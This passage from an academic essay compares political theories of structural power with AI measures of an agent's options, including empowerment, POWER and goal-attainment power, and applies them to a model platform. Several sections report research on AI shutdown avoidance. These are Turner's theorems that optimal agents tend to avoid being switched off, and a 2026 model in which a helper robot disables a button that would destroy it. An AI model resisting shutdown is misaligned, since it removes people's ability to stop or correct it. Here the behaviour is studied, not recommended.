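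A more serious difficulty is deciding whether to call an effect power or governance. Ten large investors who pull out of a country are agents with power over its government, while ten million small savers who do the same look more like governance, and it is hard to say where one becomes the other. Hayward and Lukes, in *Nobody to shoot?*, debate cases in which people are clearly constrained but no powerful actor seems responsible. They agree that political as well as moral responsibility matters to the study of power, but disagree about how to analyse these cases. We can have a name for ownerless effects and still not know whether a particular effect has no owner or we have just failed to find one.

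### Are the beneficiaries powerful or lucky?

The political scientist Keith Dowding would explain many of these cases by luck. He builds on Brian Barry, who defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises your probability of getting it.

For Barry, an actor is more powerful the more opposition it can overcome, so we can't judge its power from its success when there is little opposition. Suppose a town council is 80 per cent likely to approve a developer's housing estate if he does nothing, and 85 per cent likely if he lobbies. He usually gets his way, but lobbying adds only five percentage points. Then an election brings in councillors who dislike new building. If his chances are now 10 per cent without lobbying and 15 per cent with it, he was lucky before and never had much power. If lobbying raises them from 10 to 70 per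 cent, he may have been powerful all along without needing to show it.

Dowding added in a 1991 book that luck can be systematic, which means that some people regularly get what they want without acting because of how society is organised. His chief example is the owners of capital. A government that must soon face the voters cannot risk the disruption of a move to socialism, so the owners are safe without having to act. His test of whether people are powerful rather than merely lucky is whether they can respond if someone challenges their interests. He also warns against assuming that wherever some people are powerless, others must be keeping them that way, because the powerless may simply find it hard to organise.

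Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that luck may explain why one person wins a lottery, but not why the same group does well for generations. They point to Scandinavia, where a long history of social democratic politics has produced different incomes and welfare provision from those of other capitalist countries. Political choices therefore help to determine how much power owners have. Dowding told the magazine New Philosopher that he thinks luck is not simply chance, but also depends on how well people do compared with what others expect. This answers the objection to the word "luck", but the explanation then comes from the structure that makes the luck systematic.

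Lukes and Haglund also argue that owners constrain politicians just by running their businesses. An investor whose decision puts people out of work has exercised power over them, even without knowing who they are. A researcher who counts only deliberate interventions will miss this power. Lukes and Haglund do agree with Dowding that nobody should assume the powerful are behind every misfortune, and that anyone who alleges power must provide evidence of it.

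Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, offers a more useful test, which is whether the outcome would change if the person who benefits wanted something else. A reliable water supply brings me clean water, but it would still bring water if I wanted kombucha, so I benefit without having power. A government might keep taxes low for fear that a very large company will leave. If the company's owner came to want better schools and higher taxes to pay for them, the government would probably raise taxes, so the owner has power even if he has never spoken to a minister.

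Abizadeh goes further and describes a small-business owner who cannot move because of family duties. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other small owners can move. Abizadeh says the stuck owner has power too, because if conditions changed so that small businesses needed educated workers, all the owners would want higher taxes and would get them. This conclusion seems to me too strong for a single owner, since taxes would stay where they were if he alone changed his mind. The owners are powerful as a group, but this one is lucky to want what the others want. Whether he counts as powerful depends on whether we imagine changing one person's goals or everyone's, and anyone who designs a measure has to make the same choice.

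Dowding's objection does less damage to Strange than it first appears to. Abizadeh separates the power that people get from their position in a structure from the power to create or reshape structures, and cites Strange for the second. A flour mill may gain from hedging in the futures market, but it cannot reshape that market as American regulators can. The objection does weaken one of Strange's arguments about the United States, which was that international organisations had never taken an initiative that the country persistently resisted, because their other members may mostly have wanted what the United States wanted.

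### What is a structure, and who runs it?

Strange described four structures at length but never defined "structure", as Haggart and Germain (2025) observe in *Strangely inspired*. Without a definition, it is hard to say whether energy, for example, is a structure of its own or part of production. But she did say what each structure determines, and the four have enough in common to suggest a definition. Haggart and Germain describe a structure as a set of institutional arrangements that gives an area of activity its own logic and way of making decisions, and so defines how people normally go about it. A structure in this sense is much like a framework, but it covers all of finance or all of production.

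Carla Norrlöf, who studies the international role of the dollar, likes Strange's idea that an advantage in one structure can help in another, but finds no convincing account of how this happens. Herman Mark Schwartz gives the best answer. He shows how worldwide dollar flows add to the American state's resources, and how global protection of patents and copyrights favours leading American firms. His work gives Norrlöf a connection between finance and knowledge, but other connections would also have to be shown.

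Benjamin Cohen objects that authority over finance has spread to so many parties, and depends so much on informal norms, that nobody leads any more, a condition he calls "leaderless diffusion". If he is right, it may be pointless to ask who holds structural power over credit. Strange could reply that she herself had said authority was moving away from states, and that power with many holders is still power. But Cohen's point about informal norms is harder for her to answer. In Guzzini's terms, part of finance would have passed from power to governance, and Strange had no separate word for that.

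Haggart and Germain try to answer these objections by revising the theory. They give knowledge a special place among the four structures and divide power over it into two kinds. Knowledge-regulation is control over how people create, share and use knowledge. A drug company has it when its patent stops a rival from making the same pill. Knowledge-legitimation is the ability to determine which knowledge counts as valuable and who counts as an expert. If a city hands its planning to a data company because officials trust the company's software more than their own planners, the company gains authority without forcing anyone.

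They think this kind of authority now operates in the other three structures, and they trace its rise to a deliberate change of rules. From the late 1980s the American government pressed for strong intellectual property rights in trade agreements. The resulting 1994 agreement, TRIPS, created the first enforceable global rights of this kind. It was the main American condition for joining the World Trade Organization. This is meta-power in Krasner's sense, exercised by an identifiable state.

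Haggart and Germain also propose a method. The researcher finds the bargain that set the rules in a field and identifies everyone with a stake in it, including those it left out. The researcher then judges who had the most influence and whose interests the bargain serves, and finally follows its effects into the other structures. Haggart and Germain try this on finance. In the late twentieth century, committees of central bankers and regulators negotiated most of the international rules. More recently, companies such as PayPal, Meta and Binance have written many of the rules for digital money themselves, while governments have struggled to keep up. Haggart and Germain call this example a roadmap and do not present it as deep empirical research.

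The revision answers the complaint about definition. It gives Norrlöf part of what she wants, since expertise could plausibly connect one structure to another, but the method gives no way to recognise such a connection or judge its strength. It also answers Cohen only in part. PayPal and Binance are identifiable rule-makers, so finance may have more leaders than he thought. But Haggart and Germain still regard the United States as the most important centre of authority, and their sketch of digital money does not establish that it is.

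They do not address Dowding's objection, and their method makes it more important to answer. A researcher who asks whose interests a bargain serves can easily conclude that those who gained must have had the power. The researcher also needs to ask Abizadeh's question, whether the bargain would have been different if those who gained had wanted something else. More researchers also need to use the method. Haggart and Germain had an assistant examine 884 articles from 2000 to 2019 that mention Strange, and the great majority mentioned her only in passing.

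### Three questions for a measure

Any measure of power requires some judgement because, as Lukes and Haglund argue, one person has more power than another only if they can bring about outcomes that matter more, and people disagree about what matters. But we can still ask what a measure can detect, and each of Guzzini's three meanings needs a separate test.

As in the grain trade, the measure can register an agent's ability to change the rules on purpose only if rule changes are among the options it counts.

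To capture an agent's unintended effects on others, a measure of structural power has to include how other people's options change with the agent's decisions, including decisions about unrelated matters. A complete list of the Bundesbank's options in 1992 would not mention an Italian shopkeeper's loan, even though the bank's decisions could affect it.

To test whether a measure of structural power registers effects that no agent produces, we have to compare people's options under two arrangements, such as grain traders gathering in Chicago and grain traders gathering in Shanghai. Buyers in Cairo might have better options under one than the other, and a good measure should be able to show this without attributing the difference to anyone.

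## How AI research measures an agent's options

AI researchers have proposed several ways to measure an agent's options. We need to know what each one calculates before we can ask whether any of them can detect a change of rules, an unintended effect or an effect that nobody produces. Most of them start from the same kind of model, the Markov decision process.

### A river with three places

A Markov decision process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions.

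In a simple example, a barge carries wheat down a river that forks, with a port on each branch. This world has three states, with the barge at the fork, the north port or the south port. The current is too strong for the barge to turn back, so once it reaches a port it stays there.

| Where the barge is | If the captain steers north | If the captain steers south |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | North port | South port |
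| North port | North port | North port |
| South port | South port | South port |

Every result in this table is certain. If silt made the barge hard to steer, steering north might take it to the north port nine times in ten and to the south port otherwise.

A reward function describes what the captain wants by giving each state a number. Suppose a day at the north port is worth 0.8, a day at the south port 0.3, and a day at the fork 0. We also choose a discount rate, written γ, which is how much a reward tomorrow counts compared with the same reward today. If γ is 0.9, steering north is worth 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...) = 7.2 and steering south is worth 2.7, so the best plan is to steer north.

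The captain's options depend entirely on the table, and none of the captain's actions changes the table.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of how well prepared an agent is to do things it may want to do later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, explain the measure with the example of a corkscrew. People usually say it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open. The 2005 paper sought a single guide to behaviour that would suit any animal or robot. Klyubin and his colleagues thought evolution could hardly give an animal the right response to every situation, since its main feedback is death. But a bacterium that finds sugar, a chimpanzee that gains status and a person who earns money all end up with more options, so perhaps animals do well by seeking options in general.

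Counting an agent's actions would be a poor measure, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues instead used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treat the agent's action as a message and what the agent later senses as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the action can carry into the later reading:

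Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I(A; S) is their mutual information. Mutual information is how much knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about S. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Suppose someone presses a light switch up or down, each half the time. Until we know which way they pressed it, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing removes all of it, and no other way of choosing between up and down gives a higher figure, so empowerment is 1 bit. If a fault makes the light do the opposite one time in ten, knowing which way they pressed it still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the switch is disconnected, empowerment is zero. The barge captain likewise has 1 bit at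 the fork, 0.53 bits if there is silt, and zero at either port.

Salge and colleagues show that when each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach and tell apart. Two states give 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. Researchers often look several steps ahead, because one step may reveal little. For example, a simulated agent on a grid can move to any of four neighbouring squares or stand still at each step. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions, but many end on the same square. The agent can reach 61 squares from the middle of a large open grid, which gives 5.9 bits, but only 21 from a corner, which gives 4.4 bits.

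These figures concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it, which fits Strange's idea of power as an ability. But empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues describe a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment. By the same rule, the Bundesbank's effect on an Italian shopkeeper would add to the bank's empowerment only if the bank could observe it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of which influence to count explicit, with a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the world an agent seeks to control.

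An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Suppose an electrician may have wired the light switch upside down, and you have no idea whether they did. Your empowerment would be 1 bit if you knew the wiring, but it is zero because you cannot tell what either press will do. Salge and colleagues give a general inequality under which knowing more about the state of the world can raise an agent's average empowerment but never lower it.

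Measures of an agent's options usually treat other agents as part of the environment. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* examined simulated worlds with several agents and found that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another whose behaviour it cannot predict accurately. The other agent makes the results of its actions less certain. Agents that maximised their own empowerment therefore kept out of each other's way.

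The measure leaves out goals, which limits its use as a guide to behaviour. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a goal if reaching it leaves the agent with few options. If the captain of the barge could drop anchor, he would maximise empowerment by waiting at the fork for ever and never delivering the wheat.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues wanted to find out whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, or whether researchers who expected this were attributing a human instinct to machines. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and expressed that definition as a formula for Markov decision processes.

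Their definition follows the "dispositional" view, a prominent one among philosophers' many accounts of what power is. On this view an agent can have power in a world that contains nobody else, as the barge captain does, whereas Strange's structural power requires other people whose choices the holder can change.

They represent each goal by a reward function, work out how well the agent could do at each one, and take the average:

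POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor in front converts the remaining total into an average reward per step. In the earlier example, the captain's best total from the fork was 7.2. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8, the daily reward at the better port.

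POWER averages this result over many reward functions. In the simplest case, every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A barge already at the north port gets that port's reward, which is 1/2 on average. At the fork, the captain can choose the port with the higher reward. The two rewards are random points that divide the line from 0 to 1 into three pieces, each a third long on average, so the higher reward is 2/3 on average. The barge therefore has a POWER of 1/2 at a port and 2/3 at the fork. With k ports to choose from, its POWER at the fork would be k/(k + 1), so a third port would add 1/12 and a tenth only 1/110.

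An agent with no choice still scores 1/2, because it sometimes ends up where it would have wanted to go. In Barry's terms, this part is luck. A captain who steered at random from the fork would also get 1/2 on average, and choosing well adds only 1/6. A high POWER score can therefore include a good deal of luck, and only comparing scores shows how much the agent's choices contribute.

POWER also depends on how long the agent can keep what it wants. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay in one state forever or visit a second state, from which it must return immediately. If it prefers the second state, it can spend only every other step there. When the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, its POWER is close to 7/12, halfway between the values for a single outcome and for a free choice of two.

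The result depends on which goals we average over. If the only goal we consider is being switched off, being switched off gives the agent the most POWER possible. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing each set of goals with versions in which the states are swapped. Suppose a machine can go left, where it is switched off, or right, where it can choose between two final states, B and C. There are six ways to rank the three final states. Being switched off comes top in two, and B or C comes top in the other four, so going right is best for two thirds of the rankings. We can work this out without knowing the machine's goal. Turner and colleagues prove more general theorems of this kind for many worlds in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed. The theorems are about perfectly optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend them to the systems people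 actually train.

### POWER with several players

A Markov decision process has only one agent, and the rules have to include whatever anyone else does. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the measure to games with several players. Turner had first thought of defining a player's power as what that player could achieve against the best efforts of all the others, but decided that this was not quite right. The definition they settled on fixes a strategy for every player, written σ, and asks how well one player could do by changing only their own actions:

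POWER(i, σ) = the average, over player i's possible goals, of the highest reward i can expect while everyone else follows σ

Their theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player can gain only if another loses. Under the theorem, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

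For example, suppose Ann and Ben each put a coin on a table, showing heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the coins match and Ben wins it if they differ, so c is one dollar. If both always show heads, Ann wins every time. She can't do any better, so her POWER is 1. But Ben could win every time by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If each tosses their coin instead, neither can expect to win more than half a dollar by playing differently. Each then has a POWER of 1/2, the total is 1, and they are in equilibrium.

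The proof follows the same reasoning. A player's best reply to the others earns at least as much as the player's actual strategy. The actual rewards add up to c, so the rewards from best replies add up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if every player is already playing a best reply.

Stavrianos and Turner conclude that power becomes scarcer as players get better, because skilled players leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit. Two beginners at chess may both be in a position to win easily, which is impossible for two perfect players. They proved this only for constant-sum games, though they suspect that something similar holds more widely. Much of trade is not constant-sum. For example, a miller and a farmer can both be safer after agreeing on a price in advance.

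In the discussion below the article, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a group's total power should not increase when everyone plays worse. Turner replied that the result describes something real and that our intuitions about power are wrong. Both have a point. Ben could take the dollar from Ann if she always shows heads. But each player's figure assumes that the others do not react, so the total does not measure what the players could achieve together, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a stock of power divided among them.

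The same assumption, that other agents' strategies stay fixed, leaves out the power an agent can gain over others by giving up some of its own options. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has fewer options than before, but the other driver now has to swerve or crash. In the discussion, Turner agreed that moving first in this way gives a kind of power over others, but put it outside the scope of the work.

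Turner added a note to a later copy of Stavrianos's article, calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. Rewards adjust how an AI system behaves during training, but the system does not necessarily come to want them. This does not affect the theorem, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to a trained system.

### Goal-attainment power

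Heitzig and Potham think empowerment is unsuitable for protecting people's power because it isn't clearly connected to attaining goals and doesn't account for human error. In their model, a robot, which can be any AI system, works from a list of goals a person might have and a model of how the person would pursue each one.

The calculation begins with a person's capability to attain a single goal, such as having the wheat at the north port:

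C(s) = 1 if the goal holds in state s, and otherwise γ × the average of C over the possible next states

If the world reaches a final state and the goal does not hold there, C is zero. C is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. For example, if γ is 0.99, someone with a 90 per cent chance of attaining a goal in exactly two steps, and no chance after that, has a capability of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.88. Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from axioms, conditions they think any sensible measure must meet. One axiom is that capability is zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal. Other formulas would also satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

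They then combine the capabilities for all the goals on the list into the person's individual power:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum, over goals, of C(s)^ζ

If a person is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose, and we ignore the small reduction for delay, each C is 1. Since 1 to any power is still 1, the sum is k and the person has log₂ k bits. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose therefore has 3 bits, the equivalent of three yes-or-no decisions.

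The logarithm follows from Heitzig and Potham's axiom that the power from independent choices adds up. If you can choose any of four dinners and, independently, any of eight films, you can have 32 different evenings. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so 2 bits from dinner and 3 bits from films make 5 bits. Other axioms require that the score stay the same if the goals are renamed or if a goal nobody could reach is added.

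The exponent ζ reflects a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes. The second person can aim at any of four outcomes, but has only a 1/2 chance of getting the one they aim at. If ζ were 1, both would score 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham think the first person has more power, so they require ζ to be greater than 1, and they suggest 2. The second person then scores log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

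Scores can be negative. If chance picks one of four outcomes whatever the person does, the score with ζ = 2 is −2 bits, while free choice among the four would score +2 bits. Heitzig and Potham give this symmetry as a reason for choosing ζ = 2. They think of the chance case as one where nature has all the power and the person has none.

For a whole population they use a third equation:

P(s) = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × I(s))

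This is a long way from adding up everyone's bits. A person with little power makes a large contribution to the sum, which lowers P, while a person with enormous power makes almost no difference to it. Among the axioms behind this equation are that all people count alike and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, provided the weaker one does not overtake the other. The number ξ determines how strongly the measure favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people would have these combined scores:

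| First person | Second person | Combined score P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.68 |
| 0 bits | 20 bits | Slightly below 0 |

The last row shows that no gain for the second person, not even a choice among a million goals, can make up for the first person losing their last yes-or-no choice. This is the effect Heitzig and Potham most wanted. Larger values of ξ protect that last choice against gains by more people, up to three others when ξ is 2 and seven when it is 3. These are moral judgements, and Heitzig and Potham call the numbers that express them "normative parameters". Further equations combine P over time and over uncertain futures, again with extra weight on the bad cases.

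A robot that used this measure would limit the number of options it offers people. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to press the intended button as any particular wrong one. The person has 0.9 bits of power with two buttons and about 2.4 bits with 19, which is the best number. With 100 buttons, power falls to 1.5 bits because the person presses the wrong button so often. The empowerment formula ignores such mistakes, so a robot maximising the person's empowerment would keep adding buttons.

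The evidence about how such a robot would behave comes mostly from small models like this one. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also trained a simulated robot in a tiny grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The 2026 paper has a less reassuring result. In its model, the robot's help was worth 10 bits to a person. The robot left its pause button working if the person was unlikely to use it. But it disabled a button that would destroy it, and so permanently end its help to the person, unless the chance of anyone pressing that button was negligible.

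### Where the measures disagree

The measures give similar rankings when applied to the barge. The table's figures for goal-attainment power are calculated with each port as one goal, ζ set to 2 and no allowance for delay.

| What the captain can do at the fork | Empowerment | POWER | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose freely among four ports | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Choose freely between two ports | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
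| Choose between two, with steering that fails one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.63 | 0.70 bits |
| Reach only one port, whatever happens | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Drift to one of two ports at random | 0 bits | 0.50 | −1 bit |

Measures of an agent's options can also disagree completely. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. An assistant decides which of two sets of controls will work. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are eight possibilities per step and 512 over three steps, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. The second set has a control for each goal. The person can reach any one of the four goals at the first, second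 or third step, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and only 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, even though they can't help the person reach any goal.

Goal-attainment power ranks the two in the opposite order. The person has 2 bits of it with the goal controls, but can attain none of the listed goals with the switchboard. Heitzig helped devise this measure, so he has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

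The example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each, in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so no influence was useless. They compared empowerment with a quantity that rises with goal-attainment power, and the two measures ranked roughly four in five pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment is therefore a fair guide to what people can attain in worlds like these, but it can fail badly where people control many things they don't care about.

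### What each calculation holds fixed

All four measures take the rules of the world as given, but they differ in what else they hold fixed.

| Measure | Rules of the world | Goals | Other agents' behaviour | List of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Fixed | None, but someone chooses what the agent can sense | Usually part of the rules | One |
| POWER | Fixed | A chosen range of reward functions | Part of the rules | One |
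| POWER with several players | Fixed | A chosen range for each player | A fixed strategy for each | Fixed |
| Goal-attainment power | Fixed | A chosen list for each person | A model of what people with given goals do | Fixed, with one robot |

An agent's score can depend as much on how the researcher lists the goals as on the agent's circumstances. If "eat some fruit" is one goal, standing next to a fruit stall adds little to a person's score, but listing fifty kinds of fruit separately could add several bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating every possible state as a goal, though the researcher still has to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

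Other people can sometimes react even when a measure fixes their behaviour. In goal-attainment power, a person's behaviour can depend on what the robot has already done, because past actions affect the state of the world. But the equations give each person a score without showing who else could change it. Heitzig and Potham leave the study of how one person can affect another's capability or power to future research.

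A researcher can let the rules change even within a single calculation by making a rule part of the state. Heitzig and Potham do this with the robot's promises, treating a world where the robot has promised something as a different state from one where it has not. We could likewise give the barge captain's river two conditions, silted and dredged, and add dredging as an action. The captain's score would then include the benefit of being able to change the river.

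This works only for changes that the researcher thought of when building the model. In the discussion of Stavrianos and Turner's article, a reader called Pattern pointed out that real life differs from a game in this respect, using futures trading as the example. Someone had to think of futures before they could affect anyone's options, because they were not already a "move" in an existing game. A model of the grain trade built before anyone had that idea would have had no action for inventing them.

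## A worked model and experiments with several agents

We can use a small model of a platform to test whether option measures detect a change of framework. The model uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy and does not describe any real company.

### A platform owner and a developer

A firm owns a platform on which other people sell apps. It publishes an interface, the set of commands that apps use to access the platform's features. An open interface lets a developer reliably make any of eight products, such as a bus timetable or a messaging app, while a restrictive one allows only two of the eight. The firm cannot predict which product the developer will make, so it treats every product the interface allows as equally likely.

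A restrictive interface reduces the developer's power on each measure. If each product is one possible goal, the developer's goal-attainment power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits with the open interface and log₂ 2 = 1 bit with the restrictive one. For a single choice with no later rewards, the developer's POWER follows the k/(k + 1) rule from the river example, so it falls from 8/9 to 2/3.

The owner decides between these outcomes, so we might expect its own score to be high. We calculate the owner's empowerment by measuring how much the product that appears on the platform depends on the owner's choice.

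| Interface | Chance of each of the two products it always allows | Chance of each of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Restrictive | 1/2 | 0 |

The product carries information about the interface only through whether it is one of the six. Suppose the owner picks the open interface with probability p, so that one of the six appears with probability 3p/4. Write h(x) for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event that has probability x. Before we know which interface the owner picked, our uncertainty about whether the product is one of the six is h(3p/4). Once we know, no uncertainty remains if the interface is restrictive, and h(3/4) = 0.81 bits remain if it is open. The mutual information is therefore

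I = h(3p/4) − 0.81p

This reaches its maximum of 0.91 − 0.35 = 0.56 bits when p is about 0.43. The owner has little more than half the empowerment of a person with a working light switch, because a developer with the open interface might have made one of the two permitted products anyway.

The owner's influence is easier to detect when there are more developers. If two developers choose independently, the owner's empowerment is 0.83 bits, and with three it is 0.94. It can never exceed 1 bit with any number of developers, because one choice between two interfaces carries at most 1 bit of information. An owner that could sense the interface directly would have exactly 1 bit. Restricting the interface, however, would reduce the combined empowerment of a thousand developers by 2,000 bits.

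Using POWER leads to a similar result. As in Stavrianos's version for several players, we hold the developer's behaviour fixed and average over the owner's possible goals. Each product is worth a random number between 0 and 1 to the owner. With the open interface, the owner can expect the average value of all eight products, and with the restrictive one, the average of the two it permits. If those two are worth 0.9 and 0.7 and the other six average 0.4, the owner expects 0.5 from the open interface and 0.8 from the restrictive one, so it chooses the restrictive one.

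Averaged over all possible goals, the open interface is worth 1/2 to the owner. Restricting it helps only when the two permitted products are worth more on average than the other six, and the owner then gains three quarters of the difference. That difference averages about 0.095, counting it as zero whenever the six are better, so the ability to restrict adds about 0.07. The owner's POWER is 0.57, less than the 2/3 for someone whose switch selects one of two outcomes.

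Suppose the owner could instead order the developer to make either a bus timetable or a messaging app, and the developer had to obey. The owner's empowerment would rise to 1 bit and their POWER to 2/3. Both measures increase with how precisely an agent can determine what happens. Someone with structural power in Strange's sense leaves the final decision to others, and the more freedom the others keep, the less the result depends on the powerful party's choice.

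### The interface as fixed background

A modeller might leave the owner out and treat the interface as one of the rules of the world. A developer with the restrictive interface would then score 1 bit, the same as if the laws of physics had made the other six products impossible. The score would not show that a firm could undo the restriction tomorrow.

The modeller could do better by including the chance that the interface will change. Suppose it is open today, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner will restrict it before the developer finishes. The developer can still be certain of completing either of the two products that both interfaces allow, and has a 0.9 chance of completing any of the other six. With ζ set to 2, the developer has log₂(2 + 6 × 0.81) = 2.78 bits, which is 0.22 bits lower only because the owner might restrict the interface. If the owner were known never to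 do so, the developer would have the full 3 bits, even though the owner could still take 2 of them away.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) avoids this by assuming the worst. It concerns a person who receives messages from an AI adviser, and defines the person's power as what remains under the most harmful message the adviser could send, even if the adviser would never send it. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that people are not free while someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind. By this standard our developer has 1 bit from the first day. This score reflects the developer's vulnerability, but it is the same with either interface, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of an open one. To see both, we need to know the developer's best and worst cases.

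### Comparing the frameworks an owner could choose

This suggests a repair, which is to measure the framework-setter's power by what it can do to other people's scores:

Power over a person = that person's highest score − their lowest score, over all the frameworks the setter could choose

The platform owner then has 3 − 1 = 2 bits of power over each developer. This figure measures an ability, as in Strange's definition, because it is the same whichever interface is in place. It also covers unintended effects, because it is the same whether the owner restricts the interface to harm developers or just to save on maintenance.

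We have to calculate the difference for each person before adding across people. Suppose Clara makes games and Omar makes maps. One interface has good graphics and gives Clara 3 bits and Omar 1, while another has good location data and gives Clara 1 bit and Omar 3. The owner who chooses between them has 2 bits of power over Clara and 2 over Omar, although it can't take 2 bits from both at once. Comparing totals would miss this power, because the total is 4 bits with either interface.

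Researchers have measured one agent's power over another by subtraction before. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) wanted to keep any one member of a team of AI agents from becoming a single point of failure. They defined a teammate's power over an agent as the reward the agent would lose if, for one step, the teammate took the action worst for the agent instead of acting as it normally does.

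Li and Dennis tested this in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. One agent could fetch onions, the other could fetch tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. The agents shared a nearby pot, and each had a private pot further away. If one of them used the shared pot, they could make nine soups in the time allowed, but the other agent could ruin a soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they could make only eight, but neither could ruin the other's soups. Agents that learned to maximise reward alone ended up exposed to sabotage. When the training also penalised exposure, one of the two methods tested cut the average power of each agent over the other by about 60 per cent, while the reward fell by about 10 per cent.

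The penalty helped more in a version where mixing ingredients caused an explosion that lost 100,000 points. Agents trained only for reward were exposed to an average loss of about 190,000 points. With the penalty, this fell to about 135, and the agents again gave up a tenth of the reward. These results come from five training runs in one small game, but they show that designers can measure power over others and train agents to limit it.

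Li and Dennis's definition would work less well for the platform. It requires knowing what the developer wants. It also measures only how much worse the owner could make things, so an owner that had already imposed the restrictive interface, its most harmful option, would have no power. The repaired measure still gives 2 bits, since the owner could open the interface. Both measures give zero when every available action is equally bad for the other party. An owner that could offer only the restrictive interface would therefore have no power over how many products the developer could make, which seems right if power is what an agent can bring about.

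*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a measure that regulators might find easier to use. A firm that runs a digital platform could take many actions, such as changing how it ranks videos, and each would change what people on the platform do by some average amount. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. In our model, restricting the interface would force three quarters of developers to make a different product, so the owner's performative power is 0.75 if we count each change of product as 1.

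An investigator can put a minimum figure on a firm's performative power without knowing the firm's aims or deciding which market it is in. Any single change with a measurable effect gives such a figure, since the firm could have done at least that much. For example, if moving a video to the top of the page makes people watch it more, the size of that increase is a minimum for the platform's power over viewers. But performative power measures what people do, so it can miss a loss of options. A developer who always wanted to make a bus timetable might lose six other options without changing anything an investigator could observe.

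Competition reduces both measures. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have zero performative power. Suppose a rival to our platform lets developers make four of the eight products, including the two that the restrictive interface allows. A developer facing the restrictive interface could switch to the rival and keep 2 bits, so the first owner's power over that developer falls from 2 bits to 1. If the rival allowed all eight products and there were no switching costs, the owner's power would fall to zero.

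*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) also measures power over others by what an agent could do to them. The method is to vary one agent's preferences, hold everyone else's fixed, and list the outcomes the others would receive. The paper describes this as influence people have while pursuing their own ends, whether or not they are trying to pressure anyone, which fits the Bundesbank in 1992 better than it fits Ribbentrop.

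### Helping one person at another's expense

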